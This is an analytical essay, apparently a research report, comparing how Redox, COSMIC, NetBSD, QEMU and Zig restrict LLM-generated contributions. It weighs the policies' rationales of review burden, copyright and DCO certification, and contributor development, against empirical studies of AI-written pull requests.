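ptnpzwqd, who supported the ban on Hacker News, expected it to become less effective as generated code became harder to recognise. Projects would eventually require approval before a stranger could submit anything. Some have already moved in this direction. According to Raskin and colleagues, certain projects now require an existing member to vouch for a new contributor, and GitHub lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open or turn them off entirely. tldraw, a drawing tool, temporarily closed itself to outside pull requests while it waited for GitHub to provide better controls, as Yang and colleagues report. The machine-learning library Transformers has a milder rule, which forbids generative AI only in a person's first contribution.

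The main advantage of relying on trusted contributors is that maintainers can limit their workload without working out who wrote each patch. Being banned from the project is also a greater loss for someone who spent months earning trust than for someone who opened an account yesterday. But trust alone doesn't enforce a ban on LLMs, because a trusted member can use a model too, and colleagues may examine that person's work less closely.

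The burden would fall mostly on newcomers. They would need to earn trust before they could contribute, but people usually earn trust by contributing. One Hacker News commenter feared that closing projects to outsiders would remove a route into the industry for people with talent but no credentials. People who already know a member, write fluent English or have free evenings to spend in the chat would find it easier to get in.

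Reviewers treat people differently according to their status even without a formal barrier. Butler and colleagues also varied whether the code's author appeared to be a junior or a very senior engineer. The Microsoft engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it. Redox volunteers may behave differently, but a vouching system gives such impressions more influence, since they would help decide whether anyone reads the code.

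Redox also may not have enough generated submissions to justify shutting out strangers. Raskin and colleagues found requests marked as generated in only 76 of their 10,000 projects, and half of those had fewer than five. They searched for only a few words and labels, so the real numbers are higher, and cases became much more common in 2026. Still, a typical project that shut out strangers would probably turn away many honest people to avoid a handful of bad patches. Redox would lose people like the programmer who adds one missing relibc function and then leaves.

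A partial version might suit Redox better. Anyone could still report bugs and submit one small change, but they would have to discuss larger work with a developer first. This would fit the team's existing request for contributors' chat names. Newcomers could show what they know by testing hardware or reproducing a bug someone else reported. Someone would still have to get to know them, and that work would probably fall to the few people who already review the code.

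## COSMIC: Redox's founder explains a similar ban

Redox gave no reasons for its rule, but Jeremy Soller has given some for a very similar one. In October 2026 System76, where Soller works, stopped accepting LLM-generated contributions to COSMIC, its desktop environment. A desktop environment draws a graphical system's windows, panels and menus and supplies its basic applications. System76 makes COSMIC mainly for its own Linux distribution, Pop!_OS, and released the first stable version in December 2025. Soller has been involved from the start and appeared with two colleagues on System76's podcast as one of the desktop's originators.

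Redox and COSMIC share code as well as a developer. Redox has adopted COSMIC's terminal, file manager and text editor, so code that COSMIC's maintainers accept can end up running on Redox.

### From disclosure to a ban

According to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026), COSMIC at first accepted AI-generated code if contributors disclosed it and understood what they submitted. In August 2026 Jacob Gkau, a COSMIC contributor, said that the maintainers were already rejecting most large pull requests written by LLMs, especially those that raised copyright problems or would be hard to maintain. Gkau did not rule out small generated changes, so COSMIC may well contain some from this period.

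By 2 October the project had changed its pull request template, the form GitHub shows to anyone proposing a change. Contributors must now confirm that their code, comments and descriptions contain no LLM-generated content. They must also confirm that they understand the changes, can answer review feedback and have tested their work, and they must certify it under the Developer Certificate of Origin. Maintainers may close a pull request that lacks the confirmation about LLMs.

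Redox doesn't automatically close a patch that has no label, whereas at COSMIC a missing statement is itself a reason to close the request. Read literally, COSMIC's wording also settles the autocomplete case that Redox left open. If an LLM completed one line out of 200, the contributor can't truthfully confirm that the patch contains no LLM-generated content.

Linebender's policy for its own group of Rust projects is more lenient about this. It lets contributors accept single lines and small blocks of boilerplate from a model without disclosing them. If GitHub's Copilot assistant suggests several Rust statements at once, they should treat the result as LLM code and disclose it. COSMIC depends on contributors stating that their work contains no AI-generated content, but Linebender asks people not to volunteer such a statement because it is "redundant and unverifiable".

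System76 changed the contribution terms for Pop!_OS at about the same time, and OpenNET's *Проекты Pop!_OS и COSMIC запретили приём изменений, созданных через AI* (2026) reported both changes on 3 October. Gloor's *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (2026) quotes the Pop!_OS rule, which bars content "generated by any LLM" from issues as well as pull requests. An early version of the rule also explicitly allowed contributors to use AI for research, testing and similar tasks, but System76 soon deleted that note. The deletion doesn't necessarily forbid research, since the remaining sentence covers only contributed content, but contributors no longer have written permission for it.

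The most debatable part of the Pop!_OS rule is that it covers issues. *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), a June post on GNOME's blog site, attacked an earlier policy that also covered them. Its author thought a ban on generated code was probably inadvisable but would not object to one. They called a ban on bug reports stupid because it makes the software worse. Even that earlier policy let people use a model to translate their reports into English, while the Pop!_OS sentence that Gloor quotes contains no such exception.

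The author has a point, because a crash is real even if a model described it. A bug report, unlike a patch, also contains nothing for the maintainers to merge. But a false report still takes up their time, especially if they have to set up the right hardware to rule it out. A ban on generated reports makes sense if most of them are wrong, but System76's reported reasons are about code submissions.

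### Soller's reasons

According to Linuxiac's paraphrase of Soller's explanation, the main reason was the extra review work for the COSMIC team. People who had never contributed before were increasingly submitting LLM-generated work. Much of it was unplanned, and the team seldom accepted it. Linuxiac added that the policy was meant to keep reviewing manageable, not to oppose AI tools in general. OpenNET, which linked to a discussion in Reddit's COSMIC forum, reported that the team also wanted to concentrate on reviewing work from core members and experienced developers.

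"Unplanned" may be the most important word in this explanation. In May 2024, for example, somebody asked COSMIC to add scrolling window management, in which windows sit side by side on a strip wider than the screen. COSMIC developer Victoria Brekenfeld replied that the team was unlikely to add another way of managing windows at that stage, according to the Linux news site LWN. Brekenfeld added that COSMIC might eventually offer an interface that would let outside programs add one.

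With a coding agent, a fan of scrolling windows could now write the whole feature in a day or two and submit it. The code might work, but the maintainers would still have to decide whether they wanted the feature, whether it belonged in COSMIC or in an outside program, and who would fix it when the rest of the desktop changed. A better model would not make those decisions easier, because nobody on the team had agreed to the work.

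The one exception to the ban, for a repository called cosmic-flatpak, also fits Soller's explanation. Outside developers use the repository to distribute small add-ons for COSMIC. Each developer maintains a manifest, a file that points to the add-on's code in their own repository and sets the add-on's permissions. COSMIC's reviewers mainly check that the manifest properly sandboxes the add-on, which limits what it can do to the rest of the system. They don't review the add-on's code, so their workload is about the same whether a model wrote 100 lines of it or 10,000. A team worried mainly about the ethics of LLMs would have had less reason to make this exception.

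### How generated code shifts the cost

The argument about review burden starts with the effort that writing a patch used to take. Adding a feature to COSMIC might take a programmer a weekend, so most people with a passing idea never sent a patch, and maintainers could infer that anyone who did probably cared about the result.

Invented figures show how much that inference can change. Suppose 100 people have an idea for COSMIC, and 20 of them are careful enough to understand and test a patch. If writing a patch takes a weekend, 10 of the careful people and four of the others send one, so 71% of the 14 patches come from careful people. If it takes a few minutes, 15 of the careful people and 40 of the others send one, so only 27% of the 55 patches do. The maintainers get five more careful patches, but have to pick the careful ones out of about four times as many patches.

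An LLM saves the sender of a pull request far more time than it saves the reviewer. The maintainer of SilverBullet, who runs the project alone, described receiving generated pull requests with thousands of lines of code and a meticulous-sounding description. Producing one might take minutes, but reviewing and commenting on it could take hours or even days. A maintainer can use a model to help read the code, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is right for the project, and a model that misses a mistake when writing code may miss it again when checking.

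Reviewing a newcomer's first patch is often a good use of time only if the person stays. SilverBullet's maintainer no longer examines every change from a few contributors whose work has proved reliable, and considers this vital to running the project alone. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) describes the same problem with "drive-by" contributors, who send one change and leave, since a maintainer can't tell which of them are worth a long-term investment. If a newcomer passes the reviewer's comments to a model and pastes back the answer, the reviewer's teaching is unlikely to produce a better contributor.

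In October 2024, before the ban, Pop!_OS already required two approvals for every pull request to its components. The engineering team judged the code's quality and its fit with the architecture, and the quality assurance team judged stability and ease of use. A change that significantly affected the user's experience could need a third approval. A feature that someone generates in ten minutes might therefore need review by people on three teams.

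### An illustrative month

Suppose a project receives 30 submissions in a month and its maintainers spend 40 minutes reviewing each, or 20 hours in total. If they accept three, they have spent an average of 6 hours 40 minutes on review for each accepted change, most of it on submissions they rejected.

Suppose contributors labelled ten submissions as generated, and the project adopts a full ban. A maintainer closes each one in one minute instead of reviewing it for 40. That saves 390 minutes, or 6.5 hours, and the month's reviewing falls to 13.5 hours.

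Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on whether the maintainers would have accepted any of the ten generated submissions. If they would have rejected all ten, the project still gets its three changes, and the review time per accepted change falls to 4.5 hours. If they would have accepted one, the project gets only two changes, at 6 hours 45 minutes each. The maintainers still have more free time, but they spend slightly more of their review time on each accepted change than before. A ban makes reviewing more productive only if generated submissions are less likely to be acceptable than the others, so it matters that COSMIC's team rarely accepted them.

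The saving also depends on how long maintainers spend on bad work. If they can reject a hopeless patch after ten minutes, closing ten of them in a minute each saves only an hour and a half. It is also optimistic to assume that all ten would be labeled. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of cases. At that rate, only one or two of ten generated submissions would carry a label, and the saving would be around an hour.

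COSMIC's form could save more than that because everyone who opens a pull request sees it. Some people with a generated patch will read the form and give up, which saves the whole 40 minutes. Others will confirm falsely, and the maintainers will review their work as before.

### Acceptance and review time

Research on AI-written pull requests supports part of Soller's account. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents in about 61,000 GitHub repositories. Maintainers accepted these less often than human work. The agents were fast, though, and one developer submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years. Reviewers did not speed up to match, which is the imbalance the review-burden argument predicts.

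But some projects reject generated work far less often than Soller described. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code at 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of human pull requests, and just over half of the merged Claude Code requests needed no further changes. If each review took 40 minutes, maintainers would spend about 48 minutes reviewing for each accepted AI-written change and 44 for each human one, and a four-minute difference would be weak grounds for a ban.

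The most likely explanation for the contrast with COSMIC is who was using the model. A regular contributor using Claude Code knows what the project needs and what its reviewers object to, whereas the people Soller described were newcomers with unplanned changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), by Ehsani and colleagues, is consistent with this. Among about 33,000 pull requests by agents, those that weren't merged tended to be larger, change more files and fail the project's automated checks. The researchers also read a sample of the rejected requests and found duplicates of existing work and features that the project didn't want.

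A proper test of Soller's claim would check whether newcomers who use LLMs do worse than newcomers who don't, but these comparisons don't isolate first-time contributors. Newcomers who write every line by hand also have patches rejected, often because they don't know the project's conventions. Neither Linuxiac nor OpenNET reported any figures from COSMIC, so some of the low acceptance rate there could reflect inexperience, which a ban on LLMs won't fix. The pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected can't be used to compare the two groups either, because maintainers had already marked all of them as slop.

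Review time is harder to measure than acceptance. GitHub records when a pull request is opened and closed, but not how long anyone spent reading it. A request that stays open for a week may have taken less review time than one closed within an hour.

Linux Pro Magazine's *Gnome Says No to AI-Generated Extensions* reported that Javad Rahmatzadeh, who reviews extensions for the GNOME desktop, spends nearly six hours a day on the job and had noticed more submissions containing AI-generated code. Those six hours also include reviewing extensions that people wrote themselves. Rahmatzadeh complained of unnecessary lines and bad practices, which can spread when the developers of other extensions copy them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that a reviewer gave up those duties because of the time lost to AI slop. These accounts show that the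 burden on reviewers can be serious, but they are a poor guide to the average project because reviewers who receive few generated patches have little reason to talk to a journalist.

The 2025 studies used models that are now well out of date, and current models produce working code much more often. This should raise the acceptance rate for planned work. It may do less to shorten reviews, because a reviewer can almost immediately reject a patch that fails to compile but has to read a plausible one to find out whether it is wrong.

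### Whether a quality rule would be enough

Maintainers were complaining about careless patches long before LLMs existed. If the problem is bad work, a project could ban that and ignore how people produced it. DebOps takes roughly this view. Its developers point out that their standards of quality and accountability have always applied to contributions. They wrote these standards down in 2026 because AI tools had made it trivially easy to generate plausible content that the sender doesn't understand. COSMIC's form similarly requires contributors to understand their changes, test them and be able to discuss them. But COSMIC now rejects generated patches even when they meet all of these requirements and are arguably just as useful as handwritten ones.

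The reply is that a maintainer can't apply a rule against bad patches without first finding out which patches are bad, and that takes the same 40 minutes as before. Asking contributors whether they understand their work doesn't help much, because people who have misunderstood something often don't know it. Whether a model wrote the code is a simpler question, and an honest contributor can answer it with certainty. The maintainer learns less about the patch from that answer, but has it before starting a review.

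This reply is a convincing argument for having some quick test, but a weaker one for making that test about LLMs. If COSMIC's main problem is unplanned work from strangers, its maintainers could close any large pull request that doesn't refer to an issue they have approved. That would also take about a minute to check, and it would be much harder to fake than a statement about LLMs. The rule would stop an unwanted handwritten feature and let through a generated fix for a bug the team wanted fixed.

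In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Saffron (2025) similarly proposed that people exploring an idea with AI should not send a pull request, even as a draft. They should put the code in a separate branch, post a short video or a link in an issue or forum, and say how they made it. Maintainers can then judge the idea before reviewing any code, and if they like it, somebody may turn the prototype into a proper pull request. The fan of scrolling windows would get an answer, and the team would spend only a few minutes on it.

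Under an approval rule, somebody still has to read the proposals, and a model can write 50 of those in an afternoon too. Once a bug is approved, people can also submit several generated fixes for it, and each needs a full review. A ban on LLMs covers both cases if contributors are honest. GitHub's controls on outside pull requests don't depend on honesty, but they are less selective. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes projects' explicit AI rules as "rational responses to an imbalance", even though the company sells an AI coding assistant.

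COSMIC could combine the two approaches by keeping its ban for first-time contributors and letting people with a record of accepted work use LLMs on planned changes. That would match Soller's reported complaint more closely than the present rule. But the team would have to decide who qualifies and explain the decision to those who don't, whereas everyone can understand a rule that applies to all.

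### How far the reasons apply to Redox

Soller gave these reasons for COSMIC, so applying them to the Redox rule is an inference, though a reasonable one. Both projects are written largely in Rust, receive patches from strangers, and have a small group of reviewers. Redox has less money, since COSMIC is backed by a computer company, System76. If generated submissions became a burden for System76, a similar number would presumably be worse for Redox.

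Soller's reasons for the COSMIC ban may not explain the Redox ban, which came earlier. Redox had its full ban by 10 March 2026, but COSMIC still had a disclosure rule in August, so two projects in which Soller was a leading figure had different rules for at least five months. Soller may have thought that Redox needed protection sooner, or other Redox developers may have pushed for the ban on other grounds. The increase in submissions that Soller described in October could also have happened mostly after Redox made its decision.

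The bans also differ on packaging files. COSMIC exempted cosmic-flatpak manifests, but the Redox ban covers recipes, which are similar files. A maintainer can check a simple recipe quickly, however it was written, so Redox's developers could have exempted recipes too if review time were their only concern. They may have had further reasons for the rule, or they may just have preferred to keep it to 61 words.

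## NetBSD and QEMU: bans based on copyright and the origin of code

Soller defended the COSMIC ban as a way to save reviewers' time. NetBSD and QEMU had banned generated code earlier for a legal reason, which is that someone who submits it may not know where it came from or who holds rights in it. NetBSD is a free Unix-like operating system descended from the Unix developed at the University of California, Berkeley. QEMU imitates a computer's hardware so that one operating system can run inside another, and Redox's developers often use it to test their system.

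A ban based on copyright and the origin of code has little to do with a patch's quality, because a well-written driver that passes every test could still contain somebody else's code.

### NetBSD presumes that generated code is tainted

A NetBSD developer added the rule on generated code to the project's commit guidelines on 15 May 2024, according to NetBSD's *misc/58260* (2024). Code from a large language model or similar technology is "presumed to be tainted code", meaning that its copyright is unclear, so it may not fit NetBSD's licensing goals. Developers may not commit such code without prior written approval from core, the group that leads the project.

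The new lines extend an older rule about code that a developer did not write. Before committing such code, the developer has to check that its licence permits free distribution, ask whether the author wrote all of it, and verify that the author copied nothing. These checks don't work for code generated by a model, because the model's answers aren't based on a reliable record of which training files shaped a given line.

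NetBSD's rule is less absolute than Redox's. Core can approve generated code, perhaps because a developer has made a good case for its origin, whereas Redox declared its policy closed to discussion. NetBSD's rule also applies only to what developers commit, so an outsider who sends in a generated patch or bug report does not break it. NetBSD does not appear to have relaxed the rule since 2024. The rule names dated products, but "similar technology" clearly includes today's coding agents.

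### QEMU's ban and its partial repeal

QEMU's developers took longer to agree on a rule, and they have since replaced it. Daniel Berrangé first proposed one in 2023, arguing that QEMU should not knowingly accept AI-generated code until the law became clearer. He conceded that reviewers have always had to trust what contributors tell them about a patch's origin. But he said a written policy, together with the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), would show that the project had made its requirements clear, and contributors would then be responsible for violations.

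On this view, a ban can be worth having even if maintainers never detect a violation. But the protection is limited, because under US law a project that distributes infringing code infringes copyright even if its maintainers didn't know, although their innocence can reduce the damages.

QEMU adopted its ban in June 2025. In QEMU's *docs*, the patches that introduced it, the developers reasoned that relaxing a strict rule later would be easier than tightening a loose one. Under QEMU's *Code provenance*, maintainers declined anything they suspected of including or deriving from AI-generated content. The policy explicitly allowed contributors to use AI for research, static analysis and debugging if they kept its output out of their submissions, whereas Redox contributors have to infer that permission.

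Contributors could also propose exceptions, but the policy listed none. In *docs/code-provenance*, Paolo Bonzini objected that the original process was impossible to use because nobody knew how to demonstrate a clear copyright status given a model's training. Bonzini then rewrote it so that contributors only had to explain why they could credibly claim to comply with the DCO in a particular case. Bonzini acknowledged that such exceptions would not "solve the AI copyright problem" and would only mean that QEMU was comfortable with the argument. In September 2025, the developers considered an exception for mechanical changes, such as updating every call to a certain function. These changes can be made in so few ways that a model has little room to copy anyone's creative work.

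In May 2026, Michael Tsirkin (2026), in *code-provenance*, proposed several exceptions to the ban and added that they did not go far enough. A few days later Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed replacing the ban. Bonzini wrote that the legal concern remained but the balance of risk had changed, because projects that accepted AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble and companies such as Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. Bonzini added, however, that QEMU's volunteers lacked a company's legal backing and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time.

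Bonzini proposed allowing generated work where the project could easily remove it. Contributors could use AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. They would need a maintainer's agreement for anything larger, especially core code that other parts depend on. They would also record what they used AI for in a line beginning "AI-used-for:".

Peter Maydell, another maintainer, found a weakness in this plan. If the limits were meant to save maintainers work, an individual maintainer could reasonably choose to take on more. But if they were meant to let QEMU remove tainted code, a mistake would affect the whole project, so one maintainer shouldn't be able to waive them. Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was very unlikely. That seems right for some code, such as glue between two QEMU components,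 but a maintainer can't recognise copying from a program they have never read.

In early December 2026 QEMU replaced its full ban, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). It now accepts generated code under certain conditions. Submitters mark the code with the "AI-used-for:" label and take responsibility for it. The developers have not agreed on large changes and have postponed that decision.

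In one respect, the new rules are stricter about prose than about code. People must write their own bug reports, comments and emails to maintainers, although they may have AI correct their grammar and may quote the output of bug-finding tools. As recently as September, Bennée (2026) had explained in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that QEMU did not ban LLMs in its bug tracker. One account had filed 120 plausible reports within minutes, and another report ran to nearly 4,000 words. Copyright can hardly explain a restriction on emails, so QEMU's rule now also serves to protect maintainers' time.

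### Whether a contributor can sign for a model's output

The DCO has four clauses. A contributor certifies at least one of clauses (a), (b) and (c), and always (d).

Under clause (a), contributors certify that they created the work, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Someone who has rewritten half of a generated function did create it in part. Someone who typed one sentence and pasted in the result has a weaker claim, though the DCO doesn't define "created". As for the right to submit, if the model copied nothing, probably nobody else has rights in the function, and the contributor needs no permission. If it copied a protected function, the contributor may have no way to tell, but the certificate is still false, because clause (a) lacks the words "to the best of my knowledge".

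Clause (b) covers work based on earlier code that, as far as the contributor knows, has a suitable open-source licence allowing them to submit a modified version. A programmer who adapts a function from another MIT-licensed project can read the licence and sign. With generated code, the contributor usually can't identify the earlier work, so they have no licence to read. They could truthfully say that they know of no problem, but the clause requires them to certify that, to their knowledge, the earlier work has a suitable licence.

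Clause (c) lets someone pass on unmodified work that another person has already certified. It does not cover code taken directly from a model, because a model is not a person and has certified nothing. If a colleague generated the code and signed for it, the clause would apply, but the colleague would have had to satisfy (a) or (b). Clause (d) is not a problem, since it only records that the contributor understands that the contribution and their sign-off will stay public.

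QEMU based its ban on the difficulty of certifying (b) or (c), but the policy did not explain why contributors could not certify (a). This omission was the policy's weakest point, because many contributors edit and direct a model's work enough to have created some of it. Bonzini later narrowed the question by reading the DCO as being about the legal right to contribute code, not creative expression. On that reading, the contributor's own creative share matters less than whether the model copied anything.

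### Code that belongs to nobody

Generated code can also lack any copyright to license. In guidance of 16 March 2023, the US Copyright Office said it registers only what a human created. A person who selects, arranges or substantially modifies generated material can claim copyright in their contribution. In a January 2025 report, the Office added that prompts alone, with the tools then available, generally did not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors.

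In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the ruling doesn't settle how much of a program someone must write or edit to own it.

Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, by contrast, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. That could be the programmer who instructed the model. The provision is unusual, and the government has consulted on abolishing it.

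If generated code had no copyright, Redox would suffer little practical harm. Under the MIT licence, it would mainly lose the power to make people keep its copyright notice on that code. QEMU would lose more because it relies on copyleft, which uses copyright to make people share their modified versions on the same terms. No one could enforce those terms for a file without copyright.

Unlike the DCO, Redox's certificate requires contributors to declare that they own the copyright in their changes. A contributor in the United States who pastes in a model's unedited output probably cannot declare this truthfully, even if the code copies nothing and Redox could lawfully use it. A contributor in Britain perhaps could. Read strictly, the certificate therefore excludes much generated code even without the LLM rule. But it would also exclude a function that someone adapted from another MIT-licensed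 project, which its drafters presumably didn't intend.

### Code that belongs to somebody else

Copied output is the more serious problem, and court rulings on how companies train their models don't resolve it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a US judge held that training models on authors' books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. The authors had not complained that the model's output copied their books, so the judge did not have to decide whether such copying would be lawful. In November 2025, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that reproducing them infringed copyright. Neither case was about code. In June 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) still described the effect of training on licence obligations as undecided.

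A dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, shows how hard it can be to judge copying in software. The library had always used the LGPL, a copyleft licence. In 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite it and released the result under the MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard knew the old code well and had no right to change its licence.

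LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 12, 2026* (2026) reported Blanchard's reply that a comparison tool had found almost no similarity between the versions. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, pointed out that the model had looked at the old source at one point. Low similarity also doesn't rule out that one version was derived from the other, because a translation of chardet into another programming language would share few lines with the original, and most people would still consider it derived. The same is true of a Linux driver that a model translates from C into Rust for Redox.

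### A GPL function in a Redox driver

Suppose a contributor asks a model to write a Redox driver for a network chip. One of the driver's functions, which resets the chip after an error, closely follows a function in the Linux driver for the same chip. Some resemblance is unavoidable, because both functions must write the values the hardware requires in the required order, and copyright doesn't protect those facts. But the model has also reproduced the Linux function's division into helper functions, an unnecessary check and the wording of two comments, and a Linux developer recognises the code.

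Linux uses version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence. Anyone may copy and change GPL code, but anyone who distributes a program based on it must license the whole program under the GPL, keep the existing copyright notices and make the source available. Developers can use MIT code in a GPL program, but they can't add GPL code to a program and still offer it under the MIT terms alone.

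Redox could keep the function by distributing the driver under the GPL, or ask the copyright holders to license the function under MIT terms. Many people may hold rights in an old Linux driver, so getting permission could be slow. Redox would more likely remove the function. The coreboot project makes open-source firmware for starting computers, and its policy, *Contributing*, calls for removing or replacing code that violates somebody's rights, whether or not AI was involved.

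Removing the reset function would take a few minutes on the day after the merge, but after a year it could be a considerable job. Other developers might have made 30 changes to the driver and copied the function into two more drivers. Somebody would have to trace all of these, delete the function and everything derived from it, write a replacement, and test it on the hardware. The safest author for the replacement would be someone who had read the chip's manual but neither version of the function.

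The old function would also survive in the repository's history and in every system image that Redox had released. Removing it from the history would change the identifiers of all later commits, which would disrupt everyone who has a copy of the repository. Deleting the code from Redox also would not help a company that had relied on the MIT notice and shipped the driver in a closed-source product. The BSD family faced a similar problem in 1994, when Berkeley settled a lawsuit over Unix code by removing three files out of about 18,000 and changing some others. NetBSD then had to rebuild its system on the cleaned-up release.

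Redox has a microkernel and runs its drivers as separate programs, so if a driver contained a copied GPL function, the GPL's terms would probably apply only to that driver. If the function were in relibc, the terms might apply to every program that links to the library. Bonzini used the same reasoning to treat QEMU's core code more strictly than its tests.

The driver could also contain GPL code because the contributor showed that code to the model. Giving a coding agent the Linux driver as a reference is an obvious way to port it, and the agent doesn't need to have memorised anything. The Conservancy argues that a user's input to a session affects the licensing of the output, whatever the courts decide about training. A contributor who supplies the Linux code at least knows what the input was and can check it.

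### How often models copy

Studies of earlier models found that they rarely copied recognisable code by accident, but often enough that a project could not ignore it. GitHub's own 2021 study of an early version of Copilot found about one clear case for every ten weeks of one person's use, mostly of code that appeared in many places. *LiCoEval* (2024) gave 14 models descriptions of functions that already existed in open-source projects. Between 0.88% and 2.01% of the best-performing models' output was so similar to existing code that coincidence was unlikely. Most of the models also failed to give the right licence, especially for copyleft code.

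If 1% of generated functions were copies of this kind and each case were independent, a driver with 20 functions would have an 18% chance of containing at least one copy, and a project that accepted 300 functions would have a 95% chance. Most of these copies would cause no trouble, since many would come from code under permissive licences such as MIT, and rights holders would never notice many of the rest. The true rate is probably lower, because *LiCoEval*'s prompts described code that already existed.

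Drivers may be an exception, because models memorise repeated text best. The training data may contain only one open driver for a given chip, but thousands of copies of it, since many people have published their own versions of the Linux kernel. Current models also differ a lot from the ones in these studies, so the figures are only a rough guide for 2026.

### Accepting generated code under the same certificate

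Other projects use the DCO and reach the opposite conclusion. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, welcomes AI use under a policy last revised in September 2026. A human contributor has to understand the work and sign for it, as with any other contribution. The foundation holds that public-domain code is compatible with every open-source licence, so code without an author is no obstacle. To reduce copying, it asks contributors to turn on features that flag or block output matching public code. These filters help against verbatim copies but would probably miss a C function that a model had translated into Rust.

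coreboot simply leaves the burden of having the necessary rights with the submitter. Its developers regard AI tools, like employment contracts and national laws, as outside the project's control. This is a reasonable position, because people could always copy code without telling anyone, and the DCO never guaranteed that they hadn't. Linux also relies on a person's sign-off, and it dropped its requirement to tag AI use in October, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

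A programmer who copies a function from Linux usually knows it, though, so asking for a signature can prevent the copying or at least make the programmer reconsider. A signature is much less effective when the contributor doesn't know that the model copied something. The lack of serious legal trouble so far is encouraging, but copyright holders can't complain about copies they haven't noticed, and they could win little money by suing a volunteer project.

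In its June 2026 recommendations, the Conservancy, an American charity that supports QEMU and other free-software projects, backed projects that refuse all generated work but also considered AI tools an acceptable compromise when they greatly speed up improvements to free software. It warned against concluding too early that LLMs strip code of its copyleft obligations. For now, it recommends releasing generated work under a copyleft licence, because every widely used model has been trained on copyleft code, and it says people who prefer other licences "have more to worry about". That includes Redox, which uses the MIT licence.

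The Conservancy also calls full disclosure a moral imperative. It wants contributors to record the tool, its version and how it helped, in a form that software can search, and to keep their prompts. In the case of the GPL driver, maintainers could then respond to the complaint by listing every patch that came from the same model or contributor and checking those first. A ban lets in fewer generated patches, but the ones that do get in have no label, so maintainers wouldn't know where to look.

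The Conservancy adds that even projects with a full ban should treat a generated submission like a newcomer's inadequate first patch, with thanks and a gentle explanation, which can be a form letter. Redox's rule requires maintainers to close such requests immediately, but they can still do so politely.

### What Redox's certificate suggests about its motives

Redox pairs a certificate with a ban, which looks like Berrangé's strategy of setting requirements and holding contributors responsible for breaking them. The declaration about owning copyright also suggests a legal concern, because maintainers who only wanted to save time would not need it.

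The scope of the Redox ban suggests that copyright was not the only concern. The ban covers issues, and Open Source Says No, a catalogue of such policies, still listed it that way in November 2026. A generated bug report carries almost no legal risk, since nobody merges it into the system. QEMU, which based its ban on copyright, still allowed LLMs in its bug tracker in September. The certificate's requirement that contributors understand their changes is also unrelated to ownership.

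The ownership declaration could also be routine. Projects adopted certificates of origin long before LLMs existed, and OpenInfra and coreboot use them even though they either welcome generated code or are indifferent to it. Redox's combination of a declaration and a ban is consistent with a legal motive, but also with the developers banning generated code to save time and clarifying their licensing at the same time.

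If a company submitted a generated driver and promised to pay for any copyright claim, the developers' response could reveal more about their reasons for the ban. The promise would give them some reason to make an exception if their main worry was copyright, but not if it was review time, because somebody would still have to read the driver.

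## Zig: a ban meant to develop contributors

Zig is a programming language that Andrew Kelley created as an alternative to C. The project rejects LLM-generated work mainly because it hopes to turn newcomers into long-term contributors. When maintainers help a newcomer finish a patch, they are partly training a future colleague, but the newcomer may learn nothing if a model wrote the patch. This reason would apply even if generated code raised no copyright questions and took no longer to review than other code.

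### A broader rule than Redox's

Zig's *Code of Conduct* forbids "LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". Redox's rule is similar, but Zig also lists uses that Redox doesn't mention. Contributors may not paraphrase a model's output, share ideas they brainstormed with a model, or use one to correct their spelling, translate their comments, or find bugs. They also may not use the project's own spaces to talk about using chatbots.

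Zig's wording would prohibit all five test cases for Redox's rule, even the handwritten fix for a bug that a model found. The version that Willison (2026) quoted in April covered pull requests and bug tracker comments, including translated ones, and Zig has since added lines about finding bugs and paraphrasing. These additions make the rule clearer but harder to enforce, since a bug report looks the same whether a person or a model first noticed the bug.

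### The bet on a newcomer

Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation explained the reasoning in April in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026). Cro writes that a maintainer could often make a change with less effort than it takes to get a newcomer's version ready to merge, but Zig's maintainers help anyway because most of a contributor's value comes from later work. Cro calls this "contributor poker", after the saying that you play the person and not the cards. One successful bet was on Frank Denis, who later did a great deal of work on Zig's cryptography library. Zig also expects contributors to help with problems found after a merge, which they can do only if they understood the code.

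Cro's experience with LLM users was mostly bad. Some sent patches that didn't compile, and others sent 10,000 lines as their first contribution. Some denied using a model but sent reviewers replies that contained its mistakes. Cro accepts that a person could use an LLM and still be a good contributor. But Zig receives far more pull requests than its core team can handle, and some good ones wait so long that the people who sent them may lose interest. With so many other newcomers available, Cro thinks betting on LLM users is irrational.

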